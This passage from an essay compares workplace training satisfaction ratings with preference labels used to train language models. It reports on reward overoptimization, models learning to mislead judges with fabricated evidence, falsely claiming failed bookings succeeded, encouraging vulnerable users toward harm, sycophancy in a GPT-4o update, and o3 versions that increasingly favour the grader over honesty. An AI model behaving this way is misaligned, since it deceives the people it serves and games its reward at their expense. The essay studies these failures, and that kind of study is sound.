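The premise that the benefit comes later is false for some requests. Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. He says developers turn to preferences when questions like this, or which tone is kinder, have no right answer. If someone wants a poem to enjoy, their enjoyment is the benefit, and they have already had it when they rate the poem. Kirkpatrick made a similar point when he defended reaction forms as a measure of customer satisfaction.

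But the approval has to come from the person the writing is meant to please. A poem for a father's seventieth birthday is supposed to please the father, and a stranger who labels it can only guess what he would like. If a user wants a chatbot to be less formal with them, their own approval is enough to show that the tone is right. If they want a friendlier letter to a landlord who hasn't fixed the heating, their goal is to get the heating fixed, which a friendlier letter may or may not achieve.

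Approval of style may also count where style isn't the goal. Lambert points out that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, taste and more into a single score. The model also takes the request as input, so it can in principle learn that charm matters more in a poem than in an answer about drug doses. But if people also favor the more charming answer about drug doses when labeling, the model will learn that preference too.

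### Four requests

The premises hold to different degrees for different kinds of request.

| Request | Is the label a reaction before use? | Is approval a weak guide to benefit? | Does the benefit come later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poem to enjoy | No, reading it is the use | No | No |
| A bug fix with tests | Only if the labeler doesn't run the tests | Yes, if the labeler only reads the code | Yes |
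| A reply from a tutor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advice on a decision | Yes | Probably | Mostly |

The argument fails for the poem if the person rating it is the person it was written for. Tastes differ, so a model trained on everyone's labels may write poems that suit the average reader better than any particular reader. That is a problem of whose approval to use, and the evidence from trainee ratings is not relevant to it.

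For the bug fix, a labeler who runs the tests is reporting a result. Developers can also leave the labeler out and reward the model for passing the tests. Reading code without running it is much more like rating a lecture, because tidy code with a confident explanation can still be wrong. But tests don't cover everything that matters. Becker and colleagues found preliminary evidence in 2025 that AI agents could often write the core of a change correctly but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A programmer who knows the project would notice these problems, so an expert's approval can supplement the tests but not replace them.

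The argument is strongest for the tutoring reply, because the student rates it before the exam and may prefer a reply that spares them the effort they would learn from. In the Turkish school, students who practiced with an ordinary chatbot learned less, but their ratings didn't clearly reflect this. Expert labels may not solve the problem, since experienced tutors in StudentBench had clear preferences but there was no significant corresponding difference in learning. Approval is a better guide when the student only wants to finish an assignment tonight, because the benefit is immediate, but that student isn't really asking for tutoring.

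Advice is the least certain case. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. They will rate the answer within a minute or two, but they may not know for a year whether the restaurant can pay its rent. An expert could check the answer's claims about leases and taxes, and could notice that it leaves out the question of how much the user can afford to lose, but couldn't check how the investment will turn out. Some of the benefit is immediate, since a worried user may be glad of a patient answer, but few people would consider that enough if they lost their savings.

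None of these studies followed people who acted on advice, so the evidence that approval is a poor guide here is indirect. Part of that evidence is the large preference for agreement among Arena voters who made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that Arena voters' overall gap in favor of the more agreeable answer rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. Among the HH-RLHF crowdworkers, who only imagined being the user, the gap fell from 12.5 to 2.9 as the stakes rose. Perhaps people most want agreement when an important decision is their own, though the two groups also judged different conversations.

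Asking the user again a year later would only partly help. If the restaurant closes, the advice may have been bad or the user may have been unlucky. The user will also never see what would have happened if they had kept their savings, just as METR's programmers never saw how long each task would have taken under the other condition.

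## What happens when approval becomes the target

A company can collect course ratings just to monitor its courses. If it also pays trainers by their ratings, they have a reason to make whatever changes raise the score. Training a language model on a reward model resembles paying trainers this way, because it keeps changing the model's answers to raise the score. A correlation measured when ratings were only being collected may not hold once they become the target.

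### Keeping the best-rated of many

Suppose a company tries 16 courses and keeps the one with the highest rating. Put ratings and benefits on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume they are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of the two) with correlation r. A course's benefit is then r times its rating plus noise that is unrelated to the rating. That noise averages zero even for the highest-rated course, so the course's expected benefit is r times its expected rating. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the company can expect a benefit 1.77r standard deviations above that of the average course.

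| Courses tried | Rating of the winner | Benefit if r = .07 | Benefit if r = .18 | Benefit if r = .60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 1.94 |

Trainees' ratings of how much they liked their training have an average correlation of .07 with transfer, and their ratings of its usefulness have an average correlation of .18. These correlations are across trainees rather than courses, so they serve here only as examples of weak proxies.

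If ratings correlate with benefit at r = .07, a company that tries 1,000 courses will find one with very high ratings that helps its employees hardly more than the average course. The search wastes effort but leaves nobody worse off, because trying more courses slightly raises the expected benefit as long as r is positive. If r were negative, choosing the top-rated course would do harm. At −.06, the lowest estimate by Uttl and colleagues for university teachers, choosing the top-rated of 16 courses would lower the expected benefit by only about 0.11 standard deviations.

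Developers sometimes use reward models in exactly this way. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, make the same point about noise. If the reward model's score is the true value of an answer plus independent noise, and both are normal, then a rise of one point in the score brings an expected rise in true value of

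variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of noise)

This fraction is always positive. Noise of this kind makes the score overstate the improvement, but it can't make the answers worse.

### Content and polish

For benefit to fall, something has to raise the rating at its expense. Suppose an answer has some amount of content, c, and some amount of polish, f. Only the content helps the reader, but readers reward both:

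rating = .6c + .8f

benefit = c

Space and effort are limited, so c² + f² can't exceed 1. An answer with c = .9 can have polish of at most f = .44, for a rating of .89. The highest rating is 1.00, at c = .6 and f = .8. If training moves the model from the first answer to the second, the rating rises by an eighth and the benefit falls by a third.

Checking the ratings beforehand might not reveal the problem. In a collection of answers where content and polish vary equally and independently, this rating has a correlation of .6 with benefit, far higher than trainee ratings achieve. The table above would predict a large gain from that correlation, but that prediction depends on choosing answers from the same collection in which the correlation was measured. Training produces new answers, including some at the limit, where adding polish means removing content.

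The outcome also depends on where the model starts. Suppose its answers are poor in both respects (c = .5 and f = .1), and training always changes them in the direction that raises the rating fastest.

| Stage | Content (benefit) | Polish | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | .50 | .10 | .38 |
| Reaches the limit | .84 | .55 | .94 |
| Highest rating | .60 | .80 | 1.00 |

Benefit rises by two thirds and then falls most of the way back, while the rating rises throughout, a pattern called overoptimization. A developer who stopped early would have a much better model than one who kept optimizing, whose model would seem excellent but be only slightly better than it was at the start.

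The weights of .6 and .8 are invented, but some reward models do rely heavily on polish. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained two reward models in the standard way and tested them on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Both models picked the better answer in about 90% of the easy pairs. On the hard pairs, where appearance is a poor guide to quality, their accuracy was 41% and 50%, no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

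### Teachers whose careers depend on ratings

Universities use student ratings to decide on hiring, promotion and pay. Under the guidelines of one commercial rating system, any teacher below the 70th percentile needs at least some improvement. By that standard, 70% of teachers fall short however well they all teach, which gives them a reason to look for ways to raise their scores.

Offering students chocolate can raise their ratings of a course. Michael Hessler and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 118 medical students into 20 groups for a session on emergency medicine and put out chocolate cookies for ten of the groups. The groups with cookies rated the teachers 0.68 standard deviations higher and also gave better marks to the course material, which was the same for everyone. In an earlier experiment by Robert Youmans and Benjamin Jee (2007), students rated a course higher if the person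 handing out the forms, who had nothing to do with the course, had first offered them chocolate.

A gift like this makes ratings less informative, but it doesn't necessarily reduce what students learn, as easier courses and lenient grading might. James Felton and colleagues (2008) found a correlation of about .6 between ratings of quality and ratings of easiness for 6,852 professors on the website RateMyProfessors. This doesn't prove that students reward low standards, since a good explanation also makes a subject seem easy.

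At the University of Washington, courses in which students expected higher grades got better ratings. Anthony Greenwald and Gerald Gillmore (1997) used workload to test whether this was because students had learned more or because grading was lenient. If students had learned more, one would expect them to have worked at least as hard as others, but they reported lighter workloads, which fits lenient grading better. Philip Babcock (2010) compared classes in the same course under the same instructor and estimated that students would study about half as much in a class that expected an A on average as in one that expected a C. Study time isn't the same as learning, but a teacher who graded that leniently to get better ratings would probably reduce learning somewhat.

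John Centra (2003) disagreed, finding that expected grades generally had no effect on ratings in over 50,000 courses once he accounted for how much students had learned. Students also gave their best ratings to courses they considered neither too difficult nor too elementary, so a teacher can't keep raising ratings by making a course easier. But Centra measured learning by the students' own reports on the same form, and those reports are closely tied to satisfaction. Standards can be too high as well as too low for students to learn well, and Philip Abrami and Sylvia d'Apollonia (1999) argue that ratings help identify teachers who get the balance right. That is plausible for a course so demanding that most students drop it in the second week, but it is harder to reconcile with Carrell and West's finding that students of better-rated professors did worse in later courses.

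Teachers can raise their ratings without teaching better, but it is much less clear how many do. American university grades have risen for decades while study time has fallen, but ratings are only one of many possible causes, and researchers have seldom observed a teacher lowering standards to please students.

### Pushing a reward model too far

In experiments with language models, researchers decide how strongly to optimize a model for a score. Gao and colleagues studied how true quality changes as that optimization increases. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized a language model against each of them, and used the large reward model to check the results.

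Its score first rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the change in the large model's score, R, closely followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.35 when choosing among 16 answers and 2.43 when choosing among 1,000. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the formula, improvement peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, quality would peak when choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula with a slower decline, d(α − β log d).

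Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it still held for up to 60,000.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, because noise alone can't explain it. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping, much as it does polish in the example. Larger reward models and more labels both reduced the problem. A penalty for drifting from the original model had only the same effect as stopping training earlier.

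These results can't show what happens when the labels are wrong, because the large model's judgment was correct by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since real labelers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want. A similar decline did occur with human judges in an earlier OpenAI study of summaries by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues (2020). As the researchers optimized harder against the reward model, people's preference for the summaries first rose and then fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgments.

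Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of labels can support. They prove that the average gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, K is the permitted divergence (the same quantity as d²), M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in braces sets the limit. Once K exceeds the second term, further optimization has nothing more to gain and risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

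In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, which again used a large reward model as the judge, the benefit of extra data closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about a quarter. The researchers liken the process to using noisy comparisons to pick from a series of draws from a bell curve, which is essentially what the company does when it chooses among its courses.

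### Wrong answers that convinced people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used human judges and two tasks with known right answers. In one, a language model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program for a competition problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

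The researchers trained the model on the passages twice, once with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments and once with one built from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Those people had used an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests.

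Afterward, 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each argument. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an answer was written before or after the training.

| | Passages, judgments of arguments | Passages, Arena votes | Programs |
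|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Judges who made more mistakes afterward | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The third row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the increase. In the first column, judges ended up wrong more than half the time.

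The judges worked about as hard as before, but the answers had changed. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited something irrelevant. Afterward, they were more consistent and had more convincing evidence, some of it made up. The programs had become harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs tended to pass. One program written after training passed only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the version written before training. But it passed every test its judge wrote, while the earlier version failed the first.

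Judges' approval of programs correlated with correctness at .49, compared with .07 between liking a course and transfer. Training still raised approval without improving the programs. As in the content-and-polish example, a fairly good correlation before training did little to prevent this.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, rewarding them for right answers or for programs that passed all their tests. These models became more accurate, but their approval rose only slightly or fell. Their wrong answers misled judges much less than those of the models trained on approval. In the passage task, this was partly because the models weren't rewarded for explaining themselves well, so judges often said they were unsure. A developer who compared the two kinds of model by approval could easily have picked the less accurate one.

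The passage results now look much weaker than they did in 2024. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model usually saw only the beginning of the story. About 87% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. In terms of the earlier example, content was nearly fixed, so the model could improve only the polish.

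They repeated the version based on Arena votes with a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the added text but kept the newer model, it did little better than chance, so most of the gain came from the text. Wen and colleagues had told them that the limits were deliberate, since human judges often can't check a long source either. That is true of some labeling, but the 2024 paper doesn't mention the limits and presents its setup as ordinary practice.

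The new experiment doesn't show whether training made wrong answers more convincing, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human judges. The retrained model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and people might have believed those answers more readily than the wrong answers it gave before training. The programming result has held up better, mainly because nobody has rerun that experiment. About a third of its problem descriptions were also cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that judges found hard to read.

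### Training on users' thumbs

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can teach a model to mislead people, and they consider this more likely with feedback from users than from hired annotators. One of them, Micah Carroll, had already helped to test this. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to earn a thumbs-up from language models playing users with various requests.

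In one scenario, the user wanted to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant admitted the error, and they couldn't see whether a booking had gone through. During training, the assistant began to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another scenario, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. They approved when it supported them, and it learned to encourage them. The model had already gone through ordinary safety training and hardly ever behaved this way at first, but the behavior appeared within a few rounds.

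The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users respond this way, and gave the chatbot a description of each user's character. The chatbot learned to encourage the vulnerable users and to give the rest sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

An overall correlation can easily miss such a problem. Suppose approval equals benefit for 98% of users and is exactly the opposite of benefit for the other 2%. If benefits have the same spread in both groups and average zero, the overall correlation between approval and benefit is .98 − .02, or .96. That would be an excellent proxy by any standard in this field, but a model that maximized every user's approval would do as much harm as it could to 2% of them.

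Hired annotators are harder to exploit individually because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what works on annotators in general. Users reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation. Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated feedback isn't representative of real users, and that the scenario in which users enjoy the results of harmful choices is unrealistic. Their results show that a model can learn to target a minority of users who reward harmful answers, but not how often real users would teach it to do so.

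Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions from real users. The most strongly trained version received 28% more of them, but the team also reported that models had begun to exploit the reward, for instance with affectionate goodbyes.

The other case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

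The update had done well in automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. Like Kirkpatrick's institute, OpenAI had asked for a second opinion, but it gave more weight to the ratings.

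The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data, so this isn't a controlled experiment, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The company still considers thumbs useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. That fits the speed of the reversal, since users liked the new model in a brief trial, but problems were clear within a weekend once everyone had it.

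### Models that aim at the grader

The process described so far doesn't require the model to have any information about who or what is scoring it. Training makes whatever scored well more common. A model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader will rate highly and producing that, as a trainer might after reading the questions on the rating form.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this strategy in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which had aimed at capability and included no safety training. A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend will act alike whenever the grader and developers agree, so the researchers trained copies of the model on invented documents in which they disagree. One copy got thousands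 of articles, memos and transcripts in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while its leadership prefers honesty. A second copy got documents with the two preferences reversed.

Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
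|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. The late version was more honest than the early one if it believed the grader wanted honesty, and far less honest if it didn't. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless choices of programming style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. Over the training run, the models increasingly sided with the grader when the documents set it against users or leadership, but their choices changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other.

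The grader was an automated program that scores code, so the experiment involved no human approval. These versions of o3 also lacked the safety training that the released model had. The experiment is still relevant to preference labels because the same strategy would work on any grader that a model can predict. A model that reasons about its raters, rather than only repeating what has worked, could find weaknesses it never came across in training, including some that no developer has thought to test for.

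### When training on approval helps

The first InstructGPT model is good evidence that training a model for approval can also improve qualities that approval doesn't measure. It did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, and it invented facts about half as often (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer had to come from a text in the prompt. However, its scores fell on several standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues could reverse most of that loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the last stage.

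GPT-3 was easy to improve in this way because it had learned only to continue text and often ignored what a user had asked for. It was well inside the limit described in the example, where a change that pleases people can add both content and polish. Gao and colleagues' curves also begin with a real improvement, as does the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, in which the reward came from ordinary Arena votes by people who had never seen the stories. Once the models had enough information to get the answers right, a reward based on these general preferences was enough to raise accuracy by 23 points.

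The same reward might help less with a model that already follows instructions well and knows most of what its users ask about. The content of its answers has less room to improve, so more of any further rise in approval may have to come from polish. This could partly explain why an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings went wrong in GPT-4o, although OpenAI's account doesn't include the data to test it.

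A developer can't tell from approval alone which stage a model has reached. In the content-and-polish example, the rating rises both while the answers improve and while they get worse. Wen and colleagues could tell that their programs hadn't improved only because each problem came with tests that didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

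## Criteria that training evaluators have used instead

Evaluators can judge a course by several criteria other than liking ratings. A useful criterion has to predict what trainees will do at work or measure it directly. It also has to change decisions, such as whether to repeat, revise or cancel the course, and the organization has to be able to afford it. None of the alternatives does well on all three.

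What to measure depends on why the organization is running the course. Alliger and colleagues suggest asking the people the course is meant to satisfy, "If this training is successful, then what should happen?" If they expect fewer mislabeled containers in the warehouse, an evaluator can count those. If they only want employees to stop complaining about the training department, asking trainees how much they liked the course may be enough.

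### Better questions on the form

The cheapest alternative is to ask trainees whether the training was useful. Alliger and colleagues give the example "Was this training job relevant?", and a company that already hands out forms can add such a question for almost nothing. The answers predict later work only weakly, but about as well as tests do. Alliger and colleagues advise keeping these answers separate from answers about enjoyment, though in their averages, scales that mixed the two predicted transfer no worse than usefulness questions alone.

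Will Thalheimer, a consultant on workplace learning, wants a more thorough redesign, which he calls the performance-focused smile sheet. In TD Magazine (2016), he argues that the form should find out whether trainees understand the material, whether they will remember it, whether they are motivated to apply it, and whether they will have support afterward. It should also remind them what the course covered, because by the end of a three-day program much of the middle is hazy. And it should offer descriptions to choose from, not numbers or degrees of agreement. For a course on hazardous materials, an item in this style might ask how ready the trainee is to label containers at work:

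- I wouldn't know where to start.
- I could do it with the instructions in front of me.
- I could do it without help.
- I could do it without help and spot other people's mistakes.

Thalheimer also objects to averages. If 20 trainees all give a course 4 out of 5, its average is 4.0. If 15 give it a 5 and the other five give it a 1, the average is the same, even though a quarter of the trainees thought the course was terrible. This is a good reason to report how many trainees chose each answer, which a company can do without rewording its questions.

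Researchers have tested Thalheimer's criticism of ordinary forms, but so far he has only argued for his remedy. In ATD's *Are Smile Sheets Supported by Research?* (2015), he cites two meta-analyses that put the correlation between reaction ratings and learning at .09. That figure combines ratings of liking and usefulness, and it covers learning rather than use on the job. He supports the new forms with general research about how people learn, but offers no trial showing that they predict performance better than the old ones.

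Such a trial would probably produce mixed results. Thalheimer accepts that learners don't always know how much they have learned, yet two of his four topics ask them to judge their own understanding and memory. The students who reread a passage in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment were confident that they would remember it, and clearer answer options wouldn't have made their predictions more accurate. The questions about motivation and support are more promising. *The transfer of training* (Grossman and Salas, 2011) lists motivation, support from supervisors and colleagues, and the opportunity to use a skill among the factors most consistently linked to transfer, and trainees usually know something about all three.

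### The same questions months later

Trainees can say on the last day whether they liked a course, but they have to guess whether it will be useful. Alliger and colleagues therefore suggested asking them about usefulness one, three or six months later, and asking their supervisors the same question. They proposed this as a topic for research and didn't test it.

Evaluators can also use a later form to ask trainees what they have done since the course. QIC-WD gives the example of asking how often they use a particular skill, with answers from "never" to "every day".

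Some evidence suggests that early judgments of usefulness become outdated. *Benefits of Training and Development for Individuals and Teams, Organizations, and Society* (Aguinis and Kraiger, 2009) describes a study by Lim and Morris of 181 Korean workers. The link between how applicable workers thought the training was and how much they reported applying it weakened as more time passed since the training. That is a reason to ask trainees again later, but the workers reported both measures themselves, so the study doesn't establish that their later answers were accurate.

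Employees often describe their own work differently than their supervisors do. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, a meta-analysis covering 37,752 people, found a correlation of .22 between self-ratings and supervisor ratings, or .34 after correction. At .22, if two employees are picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating also has the higher supervisor rating 57% of the time. These ratings covered job performance in general, and agreement may be better on whether someone uses a specific skill. QIC-WD calls the correlations between self-reports and other people's reports of transfer moderate.

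Even months later, trainees don't know how they would have worked without the course, so it is safer to ask them how often they use a procedure than whether it has improved their work. Nobody in this literature seems to have tested whether ratings from several months later predict performance better than ratings from the last day, so the case for waiting is plausible but supported by little evidence.

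### Matching the measure to the learning

Asking whether trainees learned anything is too vague if the course could have taught them several kinds of thing. Kraiger, Ford and Salas (1993), in *Application of Cognitive, Skill-Based, and Affective Theories of Learning Outcomes*, sort training outcomes into cognitive, skill-based and affective, and recommend different measures for each. SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, gives examples in *Training Theory Program Design and Evaluation* (2024). Knowing facts and principles is cognitive, performing a task without errors is skill-based, and motivation and confidence are affective. Affective outcomes here are changes in the trainee, so a trainee's opinion of the course doesn't count as one.

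On the hazardous-materials course, a written test could cover which chemicals must not share a cabinet, an exercise could show whether trainees can label a drum correctly, and a questionnaire could ask how confident they are about refusing a delivery without labels. A course might do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

The same training can look much more effective on one criterion than on another. In behavior-modeling training, people watch someone demonstrate a skill and then practice it. Aguinis and Kraiger report that a meta-analysis of 117 studies found effects of around 1.0 standard deviation on knowledge, including knowledge of how to carry out the skill, which is nearly four times the effect of 0.27 on behavior at work.

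A measure that suits the kind of learning may not predict later performance. *Measuring knowledge organization as a method for assessing learning during training* applied Kraiger and colleagues' ideas to a programming course. Students judged how related pairs of concepts were and were scored on how closely their judgments matched an expert's. Scores rose significantly over the course but didn't predict results on a take-home exam 12 weeks later.

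### Skill demonstrations

In a skill demonstration, trainees carry out the task during the course while someone scores them, usually with a checklist. They might handle an angry customer in a role play, land a simulated aircraft, or label and store five containers. In a work sample, an evaluator instead inspects real work done on the job, such as the shelf an employee filled this week. Work samples count as a measure of transfer.

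Demonstrations have predicted transfer slightly better than written tests. They cost more, because someone has to set up the task and watch each person do it, but many companies could still afford them for a skill that matters.

A demonstration can mislead if it resembles the practice more than the job. Baldwin, Ford and Blume's *The State of Transfer of Training Research* describes a college baseball team whose players practiced hitting 45 pitches a day. Some got 15 fastballs, then 15 curveballs, then 15 changeups, while the others got the same pitches in an unpredictable order. The first group hit better in practice, but the second hit better in games. A coach who tested everyone with blocks of identical pitches could easily have chosen the worse method. The test should include the difficulties of the real task, such as not knowing which pitch is coming.

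Even a realistic demonstration mostly measures what people can do when they know someone is watching and have to concentrate for only a few minutes. Psychologists call this maximum performance and distinguish it from typical performance, which is how people work on an ordinary day. A meta-analysis of 144 papers about transfer found only a weak correlation between the two, though few studies had measured both and those were small. Knowledge, skill and general cognitive ability better predicted what trainees could do with their training, while confidence, motivation, conscientiousness and support at work better predicted what they usually did.

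Whether an evaluator should measure what employees can do or what they actually do on the job depends on the task. Large chemical spills are rare, and everyone will be trying hard when one happens, so a mock spill is a reasonable test. Labeling is a chore that people do forty times a week with nobody looking, and an employee who does it perfectly in front of an examiner may still skip it on the job.

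### Tests before and after, with a comparison group

None of these measures shows by itself that the course caused anything, since good scores at the end may come from people who were good already. The usual remedy is to test trainees before and after the course and to test similar people who haven't taken it at the same times. The estimated effect is then

(trained group's change) − (comparison group's change)

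Suppose the trained group's average score rises from 52 to 74 and the comparison group's from 51 to 58. The evaluator credits the course with 15 points, which is the trained group's gain of 22 minus the comparison group's gain of 7. The other 7 points may have come from taking the same test twice, or from a new poster by the chemical store.

Managers often dislike leaving people untrained, but they can train the comparison group later. *The Effects of SuperLeadership Training on Leader Behavior* used this design in a field experiment with about 70 leaders and 500 of their subordinates. Everyone answered questionnaires at the start. One group then took the course, and the other took it after a second round of questionnaires. Once both groups have taken the course, no untrained group remains for comparison, so the design can't show long-term effects.

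Such a design can change an evaluator's conclusion about a course. One experiment compared 22 supervisors who took six training modules with 22 others. The trained supervisors liked the course and learned from it, but their behavior at work and their results did not improve. An evaluator who saw only the reaction forms and the test would have recommended the course.

However, 44 people are too few to settle the matter. With 22 in each group, the averages must differ by about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Arthur and colleagues found an average effect of 0.62 on behavior across many courses, so a study this small would fail to detect the effect of a typical course about half the time.

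Comparison groups can also show that a dull method works. Lectures on cognitive tasks improved behavior at work by an average of 0.71 standard deviations across ten effects, even though Arthur and colleagues note that lectures have a reputation for being boring and hence ineffective.

A company with a dozen employees can't form two useful groups. It can instead compare improvement on things the course taught with improvement on similar things it didn't teach, which Aguinis and Kraiger call internal referencing. If a safety course covers labeling but not lifting, and only labeling improves, the course is a likely cause. This method is much cheaper, but its conclusions are less certain. If the company also bought a better label printer that month, labeling would have improved anyway. If the course made people more careful in general, lifting would improve too, and the comparison would hide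 part of the benefit.

### Ratings by supervisors and observers

Evaluators have to look at people's work to find out what they typically do. Arthur and colleagues collected studies that measured behavior an average of 134 days after training, mostly with supervisors' ratings or objective records. These measures are much closer to what an employer wants to know than anything trainees can report on the last day of training.

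Questions to supervisors should be specific. A supervisor asked to "rate this employee's safety performance from 1 to 5" may record a general impression. If the question is "Of the last ten containers this person filled, how many had complete labels?", the supervisor can check the shelf. It also helps to inspect unannounced, because employees who expect an observer may produce their maximum performance, and the visit then repeats the skill demonstration at greater expense.

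Supervisors' ratings don't always show a decline that a test detects. Baldwin and colleagues cite a study in which scores on a standardized skill test were lower when more time had passed since training, but supervisors' ratings of how people applied their skills were not. The employees may have kept up the parts they needed and forgotten the rest, or the supervisors may have missed a real decline.

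A poor rating doesn't necessarily mean the course was poor, because trainees may have had no chance to use what they learned. Alliger and colleagues point out that an evaluator can tell where the problem arose only if the test and the rating cover the same content.

### Results for the organization

Executives usually care most about productivity, costs, accidents or sales. In principle these results are the best criteria, since improving them is the reason for training anyone. Yet only 26 of the 397 effects that Arthur and colleagues found were based on them. Aguinis and Kraiger observe that methods for calculating a return on investment are well known, but that few people have published such calculations.

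Most courses are too small for their effects to be distinguished from chance variation in the figures. Suppose a warehouse averages 12 spills a year, and a course prevents a quarter of them. The company should then expect nine spills next year. But if spills occur independently and at a steady rate, there is a 24% chance of nine or fewer without any course. With ten such warehouses, the expected total falls from 120 to 90, and the chance of 90 or fewer without the course is well under 1%.

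Other events during the year could still have affected the results. Arthur and colleagues mention the business climate, which has time to change because results are measured an average of 159 days after training. If the warehouses handled fewer chemicals because orders fell, the number of spills would have dropped anyway. Alliger and colleagues add that most training can't directly affect results at this level, and that evaluators may have to correct a sponsor's expectations before they start.

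Results work best as a criterion when the organization can count them for each person. Aguinis and Kraiger describe a field experiment by Frayne and Geringer in which 30 life insurance salespeople learned self-management techniques. They sold more new policies, their managers rated them higher, and the improvement lasted for the 12 months of the study. A salesperson's policies are easy to count and depend a good deal on that salesperson. Few jobs have results like this, and it is much harder to measure how a course on meetings affected a company's profits.

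### Brinkerhoff's success cases

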